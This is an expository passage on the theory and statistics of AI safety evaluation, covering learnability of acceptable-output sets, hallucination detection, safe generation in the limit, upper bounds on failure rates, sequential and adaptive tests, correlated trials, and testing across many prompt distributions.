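*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes an example that is closer to text and that Angluin also studied. A pattern combines fixed symbols with variables, as in "I cannot help with $x$, because $x$ is dangerous", where any non-empty string can replace $x$. A pattern can't be longer than a string that matches it, so one example leaves only finitely many possible patterns, and every finite class is identifiable. An evaluator who knew that all acceptable outputs matched some unknown pattern could find the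 pattern from approved outputs. But this depends on the details of the assumption. If variables may also be empty, patterns can be longer than the strings that match them, and Daniel Reidenbach proved that for several alphabet sizes no learner identifies the resulting class.

### Detecting a model's unacceptable outputs

An evaluator may need to know only whether a particular model ever produces an unacceptable output, not exactly which outputs are unacceptable. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether this is easier to determine. A hallucination is an output that sounds convincing but is false. In their setup, $K$ is the set of all correct statements and $G$ is the set of everything the language model can output. A detector receives a list of the statements in $K$ one at a time, as in Gold's model,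 and can also check whether a given string is in $G$. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether all of $G$ lies inside $K$. It succeeds if, for every $K$ in the class, every list of $K$ and every $G$, its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

They proved that a countable class allows such a detector exactly when the class is identifiable, so detection from correct examples alone is no easier than Gold's problem. If the class is identifiable, the detector runs a learner that identifies it and searches a growing set of strings for one that the model produces but the learner's current guess excludes.

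The other direction turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate set as a model's output and runs the detector on it. It guesses the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and in which the detector currently finds no hallucinations. The examples rule out any candidate that lacks a member of $K$, and the detector rules out any that contains all of $K$ and something more.

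Suppose a model can produce every string, and the acceptable outputs are either all strings or some finite set. The adversary lists one acceptable string repeatedly until the detector reports that the model produces something unacceptable. The detector must eventually report this, because that string might be the only acceptable one. The adversary then adds a new string and repeats both until the detector reports the same thing again. If the adversary continues forever, adding every string in turn, everything the model produces is acceptable, but the detector has reported otherwise infinitely often.

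Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from correct examples is typically impossible, but how often that is true depends on the class. By their own theorem, a detector exists for the class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, which they mistakenly give as an example of a class with none. The detector takes the smallest number it has seen and checks whether the model produces anything that isn't a multiple of it.

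A weaker guarantee is available for every class. The evaluator numbers all possible strings and goes down the list until it reaches one that the model produces but that has not yet appeared among the approved examples, extending its search limit by one string at each step. It reports "all acceptable" whenever this stopping point advances and "something is unacceptable" otherwise. If the model produces an unacceptable string, that string never appears among the approved examples, so the stopping point can never pass it and the evaluator settles on "something is unacceptable". If every output is acceptable, the stopping point keeps advancing and the evaluator never settles on that verdict. The presence of unacceptable outputs is therefore verifiable in the limit from approved examples alone. The method would be frustrating to use, though, because it may keep wrongly reporting unacceptable outputs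 from a safe model forever.

### What labelled wrong examples add

Gold also considered a list that contains every possible string, each marked as belonging to $K$ or not. With such a list, a learner can identify any countable class by guessing the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from $K$ on some string, and the label on that string eventually rules it out. This includes candidates that contain all of $K$ and more, which examples from $K$ alone could not rule out.

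Karbasi and colleagues proved a matching result for detection. A detector that receives every string with a correct label can succeed for every countable class. It follows the bold evaluator's policy and classifies the model as not hallucinating until it receives a string labelled "wrong" that the model produces. The labelled wrong examples make it possible to refute the claim that every output is acceptable.

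The theorem gives less theoretical support to training methods that use human feedback than Karbasi and colleagues think. Its detector is a growing blacklist that can reject a model only when someone has labelled the exact output the model produces. It doesn't use the class of candidates, ignores all the correct examples, and never infers anything about one output from the label on another. People can label only a tiny share of possible outputs, so labels are useful in practice if a classifier can extend them to other outputs. The evidence that it can comes from experiments. Karbasi and colleagues cite Niu and colleagues, who improved hallucination detection by fine-tuning language models on text in which people had marked the errors.

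Gold's method of elimination is a better guide to which labels are useful. A label on a string helps the learner eliminate candidates only if the remaining ones classify that string differently. If a classifier already rejects all obvious bomb recipes, labelling another thousand of them changes little. Labelling a reply unacceptable when it warns the user about the danger and then explains the procedure may rule out a whole family of overly lenient rules.

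### Producing only safe outputs

A language model has an easier task than an evaluator who must find the whole boundary, because it only has to produce acceptable outputs and can stay well away from doubtful ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Their learner sees the same kind of list as Gold's, but after each example it outputs a string instead of naming a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a member of $K$ that hasn't yet appeared on the list. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable class of infinite sets.

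For instance, let the candidates be all infinite arithmetic progressions, some extending only upwards and others in both directions. No learner can identify this class, because no finite number of examples shows whether a progression continues downwards for ever. But a learner who has seen 7 and 19 knows that the step between neighbouring terms divides 12, so 31, 43, 55 and so on all belong to $K$, whichever progression it is.

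For classes without such a structure, the algorithm looks for a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, where each set lies inside the one before it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that $K$ eventually enters this sequence and stays in it, and every set after it lies inside $K$. The algorithm outputs a new string from the latest set it has reached, so it eventually stops making errors. However, these sets may keep shrinking, and the outputs may come from an ever narrower part of $K$.

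In this result, a string is wrong only if it lies outside $K$, and there is no separate notion of harm. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos add one in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. Their adversary picks two hidden sets, the target language $K$ and a harmful language $H$, and lists the members of both, labelling strings 1 for membership in $K$ and 0 for membership in $H$. Some strings belong to both, so the label 1 does not mean that a string is safe. Such a string may first appear with a 1 and get its 0 a million examples later. The safe strings are the members of $K$ that are not in $H$, written $K \setminus H$.

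*Safe identification* means eventually naming the set of safe strings, $K \setminus H$, and never changing that answer. *Safe generation* means that if there are infinitely many safe strings, the learner eventually outputs only new ones. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually output only the special symbol ⊥, meaning that it can't go on producing safe strings.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues construct two classes for which no learner achieves safe identification. Harmful examples count against some candidates, but they don't amount to Gold's complete labelled list, because the learner never sees strings outside both $K$ and $H$. The researchers also prove that no method for safe generation works for every pair of classes, because such a method could be used to identify every class in Gold's sense, which is impossible. The conversion uses one candidate as $K$ and another as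 $H$. If the method finds no safe string, the candidate used as $K$ lies inside the other. The learner can then put smaller candidates before the larger ones that contain them, to avoid guessing too broadly.

The need to recognise when no safe outputs remain is not the only obstacle. The proof also covers a relaxed version in which the learner may output anything in that case. Here is an example in which a learner fails even though it has infinitely many safe outputs to choose from. Number all possible chemistry answers and all possible recipes, and suppose that one of these descriptions is true:

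- For some number $n$, $K$ contains every chemistry answer and the first $n$ recipes, while $H$ contains the first $n$ chemistry answers and every insult.
- $K$ contains every chemistry answer and every recipe, while $H$ contains every chemistry answer and every insult.

The adversary starts with examples that fit the first description for $n = 1$, and immediately shows the one recipe in $K$. The only new safe outputs are then chemistry answers after the first, so the learner must eventually give one. The adversary then moves to $n = 2$ by listing a second recipe in $K$ and a second chemistry answer in $H$, and so on. If the process never stops, every chemistry answer is harmful, and the learner has returned to chemistry infinitely often even though it could have produced recipes for ever.

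Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs no change if $K$ and $H$ have only finitely many strings in common. Those strings all appear with the label 0 at some point, and after that every new member of $K$ is safe. The problem is also solvable if removing any candidate for $H$ from any candidate for $K$ leaves infinitely many strings. The learner can then choose a small candidate for $K$ and a large one for $H$, because a candidate for $H$ that is too large only makes the learner avoid some safe strings. The chemistry example does not meet this condition, since removing every chemistry answer from a $K$ with three recipes leaves only the three recipes.

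The same authors also argue that safe generation can be impossible even when both classes are identifiable, because no program can decide in general whether one infinite set lies inside another. That reason alone is not enough, because a program can settle the question in the limit by answering "yes" until it finds a string in the first set that is not in the second. But the definition also requires the program to distinguish finitely many safe strings from infinitely many. This problem has the same form as the question of whether failures ever stop, and here no program can solve it for all pairs of sets, even in the limit.

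They suggest that narrow definitions of harm make safe generation achievable, and give the example of a ban on all strings containing the word "bomb". A model can easily obey this rule and still explain how to build a bomb without using the word. So a definition narrow enough to make safe generation possible may leave out much of the harm people want to prevent.

An evaluator who only checks a finished model against $H$ has an easier task than a learner who has to generate. Every harmful string eventually appears with the label 0, so the evaluator can answer "no harmful output" until a harmful string that the model produces appears. A model that produces only gibberish would pass, because this check does not test whether the outputs belong to $K$.

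### From the theorems to a real classifier

These models make some things easier for the learner than they are in practice, giving it perfect labels, unlimited time and at least one candidate that is exactly right. The impossibility results hold even with these advantages, so a developer can't dismiss them by pointing out that real labels contain errors. The positive results depend on the advantages, so they don't guarantee that a real classifier will work.

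Learning is harder when examples come in the worst-case order, but Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for examples drawn at random. A guess that is too broad fits every approved example, whatever the order. The range of candidate sets may be unrealistic, however. The theorems require one method that works for every set in a class, whereas a developer needs it to work for only one set of acceptable outputs. Knowing enough about that set to exclude most of the class could make the problem solvable, as in the case of patterns. Methods that tolerate a small rate of errors on random examples offer a different guarantee, which doesn't require finding the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

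A single wrong label can make the simple methods above fail. If someone labels an acceptable output "wrong" and the model produces it, the blacklist detector rejects the model permanently. A learner that eliminates candidates could likewise eliminate the right one. According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Jain extended Gold's model in 1994 to lists with infinitely many errors, by limiting how densely the errors occur. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether their detection result still holds when some of the examples labelled "wrong" are mislabelled. Even careful labellers will make such errors, because rules like AfriGuard's require them to judge whether a reply shows that the model recognised a danger or was useless by accident.

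Two tasks can both be possible given unlimited time and still differ greatly in difficulty. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify the right one by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears, but the first such string may come arbitrarily late. Generating new strings from the right language is easy from the start, because any string of even length belongs to both. But Arenas and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, that generation needs an infeasible number of examples even when the candidates are the regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

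Karbasi and colleagues also simplify by treating a model as a fixed set of outputs, $G$, and they count it as hallucinating if any string in $G$ is outside $K$. A language model that chooses its words at random may give almost every string some tiny probability, so it would count as hallucinating even if it erred only once in a trillion replies. They propose as future work a detector that reports only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

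## Failure rates when a model's answers vary

A language model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. For such a model, it is often more useful to ask how likely a failure is than whether one can happen. The failure rate is the probability that the model fails on a single run, either of a given prompt or of a prompt drawn from a stated distribution.

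A test record almost never proves or disproves a claim about a failure rate. A model with a failure rate of one in a thousand could fail ten times in a row, although the chance of that is only $10^{-30}$, and a model that fails 99% of the time could pass ten times in a row. The only exceptions are that one failure proves the rate isn't zero, and one pass proves it isn't 100%.

### Bounded error instead of proof

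Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, replace proof with tests whose chance of error does not exceed a limit $\alpha$ that the evaluator chooses in advance. A claim is *statistically verifiable* if, for every $\alpha$ above zero, some method, which may depend on $\alpha$, meets two conditions. If the claim is false, the chance that the method ever outputs "true" is at most $\alpha$. If the claim is true, then with probability one the method eventually outputs "true" and continues to do so forever.

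Their main theorem is that the statistically verifiable claims are exactly the open sets in a certain topology, just as the verifiable claims about pass/fail records are the open sets of records. The points in this topology are probability distributions, and two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probability to every event the evaluator can observe. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, that the possible results form a space with a notion of distance, and that a countable collection of basic observations generates the open sets of this space. It also assumes that a result has zero probability of landing exactly on the border of a basic observation. Pass/fail results always meet this last condition, but it matters for measurements such as lengths, where no measurement of finite precision can show that a value is exactly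 one half.

A verifiable claim must be open. Suppose a claim is not open, so it is true of one distribution but false of others arbitrarily close to it. A method that verifies the claim must, at some sample size, return "true" with probability above $\alpha$ under the first distribution. At that sample size, the probability is almost the same under a close enough distribution, so it also exceeds $\alpha$ under some distribution where the claim is false, which breaks the limit on errors.

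### One rate and one threshold

For a single failure rate $p$, closeness between distributions is just closeness between numbers. "$p$ is above $p_0$" is therefore open and statistically verifiable. Genin and Kelly's test declares it true after $n$ trials if the share of failures is at least $p_0 + t_n$, where

$$t_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\alpha}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share exceeds the true rate by $t_n$ with probability at most $6\alpha/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\alpha$ over all $n$, so the evaluator can check after every trial without exceeding the limit. With $p_0$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 5%, the test needs a failure share of 10.3% after a thousand trials, 2.2% after a hundred thousand and 1.4% after a million.

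"$p$ is at most $p_0$" is the opposite claim, so it is refutable. It isn't verifiable, because it is true at $p_0$ and false at every rate just above. The evaluator can still decide the question in the limit by answering "above" whenever the share of failures reaches $p_0 + t_n$ and "at most" otherwise. If $p$ is at most $p_0$, the chances of error have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many errors occur. If $p$ is above $p_0$, the share tends to $p$ while $t_n$ shrinks to zero, so the answer eventually stays at "above". The answer settles correctly with probability one but not on every possible record, since a model that fails half the time could in principle pass forever.

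The claim that the failure rate $p$ is *below* a threshold $p_0$ is open, so a safety evaluator can use passes to establish it with as small a chance of error as they like, which no number of passes can do for the claim that $p$ is zero. But if the true rate is only just below $p_0$, the evaluator may need an enormous number of trials, and the theorem doesn't limit how many.

### Infinitely many prompts, each with its own rate

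Suppose every prompt on an infinite list has its own failure rate. The evaluator runs prompt 1, then prompts 1 and 2, then prompts 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so every prompt gets unlimited trials.

The claim that some prompt's failure rate exceeds $p_0$ is verifiable. The evaluator runs a separate test for each prompt and allows an error chance of $\alpha/2$ for the first, $\alpha/4$ for the second, $\alpha/8$ for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$. Genin and Kelly use this method to show that, for any countable list of verifiable claims, the claim that at least one of them is true is also verifiable. The claim that no prompt's failure rate exceeds $p_0$ is therefore refutable, but it isn't verifiable, because an untried prompt could have any failure rate.

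A developer might want the stronger assurance that all rates stay below $p_0$ by some fixed margin. With $p_0$ at 1%, this holds if no rate is above 0.9%, but fails if the rates run 0.9%, 0.99%, 0.999% and so on, even though none reaches 1%. The claim amounts to "all rates are at most 0.9%, or all are at most 0.99%, and so on". Each claim on this list is refutable, and Genin and Kelly prove that a claim is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of refutable claims. As in the proof of Kelly's theorem, the evaluator names the first claim on the list that the tests haven't rejected, and settles on one exactly when there is a margin.

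No method can be right in the limit both for models that have a margin and for models that don't. A model whose failure rates are all zero has a margin, so a method that is right in the limit must, at some trial, have a better than even chance of returning "margin". The evaluator has used only finitely many prompts by then, so raising the rate of an unused prompt to 0.9% doesn't affect that chance. The new model still has a margin, so the method must again have a better than even chance of returning "margin" at some later trial. We can then raise the rate of another unused prompt to 0.99%, and so on. The resulting model has no margin, because its rates get arbitrarily close to 1%, but the method has a better than even chance of returning "margin" at infinitely many trials.

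Evaluators usually avoid this problem by drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution and estimating a single overall failure rate. A prompt that always causes a failure but comes up once in a billion draws adds only a billionth to that rate. The overall rate is a reasonable measure if people choose prompts in roughly the same way, but it offers little reassurance when somebody is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail.

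### The rule of three

If the failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives $np = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. So if the true rate were above $3/n$, $n$ straight passes would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% describes how often this procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model is safe.

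Failures raise the bound. With one failure, the evaluator solves $e^{-x}(1+x) = 0.05$ for $x = np$, which gives about 4.7.

| Failures in the record | 95% upper bound | Trials for a threshold of one in 1,000 | Trials for one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. Suppose the plan is 3.0 million clean trials, but a failure turns up and the evaluator continues to 4.7 million to try to pass the model on the second row. A model exactly at the threshold then has a 7.6% chance of wrongly passing, instead of 5%. If the evaluator keeps extending the test whenever the model falls short, such a model will eventually pass with probability one.

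*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this reasoning to dangerous capabilities. They ask when $k$ failures in $n$ independent trials justify concluding that a model's rate is below a threshold $p_0$, and derive exact tests for samples of any size. They applied these tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and ten give 26%. Neither bound is much reassurance about a model that thousands of people will try to misuse, even if the trials bring out everything the model can do.

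They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. Under the simplest, the Bonferroni correction, an evaluator who tests 20 capabilities allows each test a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which roughly doubles the number of clean trials needed per capability. The correction limits the chance that *any* of the 20 separate statements is wrong, and whether it is necessary depends on the decision. If the developer releases the model only when all 20 tests find nothing, the correction is unnecessary, because a model that has one of the capabilities already has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it.

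### Stopping early

An evaluator can run fewer trials by using a test that allows early stopping. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test and report that, for a model that lacks the capability, it cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% with the same protection against error.

To run one, the evaluator picks an unacceptable failure rate, say 1%, and a clearly acceptable one, say 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the record is at 0.1% than at 1%. Each pass multiplies this ratio by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.009$, and each failure divides it by ten. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below 1%. If it falls to 1/10, the evaluator stops without drawing that conclusion.

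The sequential test ends after 332 trials if the model never fails. A fixed-size test needs 473 trials, with one failure allowed, to give a model with a 0.1% failure rate at least a 90% chance of passing. The sequential test saves trials only on average, and a single failure can extend it to 587 trials.

The limit of 20 works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money. If the true rate is 1% or more, each trial is a fair or losing bet, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which the auditor chooses which groups of cases to examine as the audit proceeds. The auditor bets against the claim that every sufficiently large group meets a minimum level of performance. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money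 on average, so a large gain is evidence of a weak spot even though the auditor went looking for one.

### When more trials make the right verdict less likely

A larger fixed-size test can be less likely to reach the right verdict than a smaller one. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator can allow no failures in 299 to 472 trials, and one failure in 473. A model whose true failure rate is 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing with 299 trials, 62% with 472 and 92% with 473. The chance falls between 299 and 472 because each extra trial is another opportunity to fail, while the number of failures allowed stays at zero.

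The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a fall a chance reversal. Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes a study of 100 patients that has a better than 50% chance of detecting a drug's real benefit, and a repeat with 150 patients that has only a 40% chance. The second team may well fail to confirm a true result, and people may wrongly trust the larger study more. The same could happen when a regulator repeats a developer's evaluation on a larger scale.

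*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, an evaluator can't always avoid such falls in the chance of a correct verdict if the chance of a false one is to shrink to zero as the data grow. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly at the threshold. At some sample size, the evaluator has some chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below the threshold, and at some larger size this chance must be lower. If the rate is instead very slightly below the threshold, the chance of reaching that conclusion is almost the same as before at each size, so it still falls as the sample grows, but now the conclusion is correct.

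The same work shows that for any statistically verifiable claim, the evaluator can use a method that keeps the falls within any chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point, as the sample grows. With the ordinary test, the evaluator can at least choose a sample size at which the number of failures allowed has just gone up, such as 299, 473 or 628.

### One attempt and many attempts

A bound on the failure rate applies to one attempt, but someone who wants a model to do something dangerous can usually try again. If each of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most $1{,}000p$. Keeping this below 1% requires $p$ to be about one in 100,000, and showing that $p$ is this low takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

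*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones. The evaluators started two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and neither model reached the next one. These results don't rule out an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone, because a model with that chance would still have a 2.5% probability of failing forty times in a row.

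How dangerous such a model would be depends on how much progress it loses when it misses a milestone. If every miss sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of about one in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the record then supports, with 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% over up to 169 attempts at individual milestones (185 with a computer-assisted proof). If the model keeps its progress after a miss, that limit falls to 10 attempts. The evaluators' forty results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about how the model would work in practice.

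### What engineers learned about very small rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for civil aircraft as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

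Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, demonstrating this failure rate through failure-free testing would take three times as long.

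Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help enough. For one program, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rates after successive repairs and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate was acceptable. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to first reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one control system, multiplying the testing time by almost twelve multiplied the average time between failures by less than four. A repair may also introduce a new bug, and only another long run of the program can give confidence that it hasn't.

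Language models are easier to test than flight-control software in one respect, because evaluators can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real time to pass. At one second per reply on 1,000 copies, three million trials take 50 minutes, and three billion take about 35 days. If each trial is an hour-long agent task, however, three million take 125 days. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Over the three million trials needed for a threshold of one in a million, a judge that wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 replies would raise about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

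*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes fitting a curve to test results to certify that an image classifier, such as a pedestrian detector, has a failure rate of at most $10^{-9}$. The procedure slightly alters test images, records how confident the classifier is in its second choice, checks that these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, and uses the distribution to estimate the probability of a mistake. But a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, and a sample of a thousand scores will usually contain nothing beyond three and a half. The certificate therefore depends on the far end of the curve, where the sample can't show whether the curve fits. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method yet existed for validating such levels in complex software. They were considering evidence from failure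 counts, growth models and engineering judgement, but a better curve fit doesn't add evidence about the far end.

### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are an AI system already in use, and in 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill people less often than human drivers do. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes their result that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the rule of three again, since $3.0/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ is about 275 million.

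The required 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016, when no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. But Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in mid-2025, and by 2026 its total was of the same order as the requirement. Mileage alone doesn't establish how its cars compare with human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Waymo also changed its software along the way, and its routes are not a random sample of American roads.

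Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Reading from RAND's graph, Bishop put the requirement at about a million miles. Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers are also mostly based on crashes, and have found fewer injury crashes for its cars. To infer anything about deaths from these comparisons, one has to assume that driverless cars don't have fewer but deadlier crashes. An evaluator of language models makes a similar assumption when using minor rule-breaking, which is common enough to count, as a guide to rare catastrophic behaviour.

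### When trials are not independent

All the sample sizes above assume that trials are independent, because they come from multiplying the probabilities of separate trials. Suppose an evaluator reaches three million trials by running 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If runs of the same prompt almost always agree, the evaluator has only about 3,000 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate for newly drawn prompts is then close to one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

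A hidden cause that affects every trial can make test results even more misleading. For example, a company's server might have a safety filter that works in only half of all weeks, and the model might often fail without it. An evaluator who ran all the tests in one week would have a 50% chance of a clean record, whether the test had a hundred trials or three million. Cars in a fleet have the same problem when they all run the same faulty update.

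Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 10% of campaigns, and the model always passes a milestone when the factor is present and always misses it otherwise. In a new campaign, the model has a 10% chance of passing each milestone, so multiplying those chances would give a 1% chance of passing both. The true chance is 10%, because a model that passes the first always passes the second.

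Trials don't always need to be fully independent. If the chance of a failure on each trial is at least $p_0$ whatever happened before, the chance of $n$ passes is still at most $(1-p_0)^n$. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the opposite condition for alarms during deployment. If the chance of an unsafe event, given everything so far, never exceeds a reference rate, the probability of a false alarm stays within its limit, even when the events depend on each other. But an evaluator who relies on the first condition learns only that the risk was below $p_0$ on at least one trial. In the example with the filter, this is true during a good week, but the evaluator can't infer the next week's risk from it.

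Developers may hope to reach very low failure rates by combining several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous output in 30,000, and they miss independently, both will miss the same one about once in a billion. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft, where several separately written programs vote on each answer, and found that the weakness was the assumption that the programs fail independently. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes that affect the same inputs. Testing each safeguard alone can't rule out such shared failures. Evaluators can test the safeguards together, but to show that joint misses are as rare as one in a billion, they would need about three billion trials without a joint miss, as many as for a single safeguard with that failure rate.

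## From tested inputs to untested ones

A failure rate is always relative to some distribution of prompts. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 questions at random from those that students ask a homework helper, and the model passes on all of them. Its failure rate on students' questions is then probably below one in 1,000. The evaluator still doesn't know how often the model fails on nurses' questions, or whether a particular student's question would make it fail. Learning the first means inferring one average from another, while learning the second means inferring from an average how the model behaves on every single input. Wu and colleagues worked out how many tests each inference takes. The number can be manageable for the first, but no practical number is enough for the second unless the evaluator can assume something about the model.

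### Averages over many environments

An *environment* is a distribution of prompts, such as the questions nurses ask. An evaluator can estimate a model's failure rate in a single environment by drawing prompts from it at random and counting failures. About 18,400 trials give the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality and doesn't depend on the model's size or how it works.

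With $m$ environments, the evaluator can repeat this in each one. Wu and colleagues prove that if the environments have nothing in common, no method needs far fewer tests. Estimating all $m$ rates to within $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests.

In the proof, each environment consists of a single prompt. For each prompt, a separate coin toss sets the model's failure probability to either $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$. Results on one prompt give no information about the others, so the evaluator has to work out each toss separately. In $k$ runs of a prompt, the share of failures typically differs from the true rate by about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is small compared with the $4\varepsilon$ gap between the two possible rates only once $k$ is of the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With far fewer than $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests in total, some prompt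 gets too few runs. Choosing tests based on earlier results doesn't help, and neither does asking only for the failure rate in the worst environment, because any of them could be the worst.

For 100 separate environments and a margin of one percentage point, the simple method takes about 4.1 million trials. Showing that all the rates are low takes far fewer. If the model passes all 299 trials in each environment, 29,900 in total, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that no environment has a failure rate of 1% or more. But this number of trials also grows in proportion to the number of environments.

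When environments share prompts, one test can count towards several of them. The evaluator draws prompts from a common distribution $q$ and estimates the failure rate in environment $i$ by multiplying each result by a weight $p_i(z)/q(z)$, then averaging. The weight is how many times more likely the prompt $z$ is in that environment than under $q$. It corrects for prompts that $q$ produces too often or too rarely, so the estimate is right on average. But the estimate can be noisy, because a single prompt with a large weight can change it a lot.

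The noise depends on the mean square of the weights. Wu and colleagues write $1+V$ for the mean square in the worst environment under the best choice of $q$. They show that on the order of $(1+V)\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tests are enough, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. The table gives $1+V$ for three arrangements of 100 environments of equal size, each with all its prompts equally likely.

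| The 100 environments | Weights | $1+V$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share no prompts | 100 on an environment's own prompts, 0 on the rest | 100 |
| Have half their prompts in common, and the other half private | 5.5 on the common prompts, 55 on its private ones, 0 on the rest | about 30 |
| Are random halves of one large pool | 2 on its own prompts, 0 on the rest | about 2 |

In both of the last two rows, any two environments share about half their prompts, but the arrangement with private halves takes some fifteen times as much testing as the pool. With private halves, the evaluator still has to cover 100 separate sets of prompts. In the pool, every prompt belongs to about fifty environments, so nearly every test is relevant to more than one.

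When environments overlap, testing can be manageable even if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a conversation has $k$ messages, each hostile with probability $\theta$ and friendly otherwise, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 counts as an environment. The number of tests needed then grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

These savings require the evaluator to know the distributions, because the weights come from them. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge and leave partly unknown environments for later work. A developer with records of past conversations may come close to full knowledge for existing users, but nobody can calculate weights for users who haven't arrived yet.

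### Claims about every input

Some claims are not about averages. A developer may want to state that a model adds any two numbers correctly, or that no input makes it reveal a password. To study such claims, Wu and colleagues let the inputs be strings of $n$ bits and the model a small program that passes or fails on each. The evaluator has to estimate how many inputs fail, to within $M$. They prove that no evaluator who makes at most $T$ queries can do this with probability $2/3$ for every small program if

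$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

With 40-bit inputs and a margin of $M = 100$, for example, the proof starts with a fair coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the program passes on every input, and if it lands tails, the program fails on a randomly placed run of 201 consecutive inputs (reading each input as a number from 0 to $2^{40}-1$) and passes on the rest.

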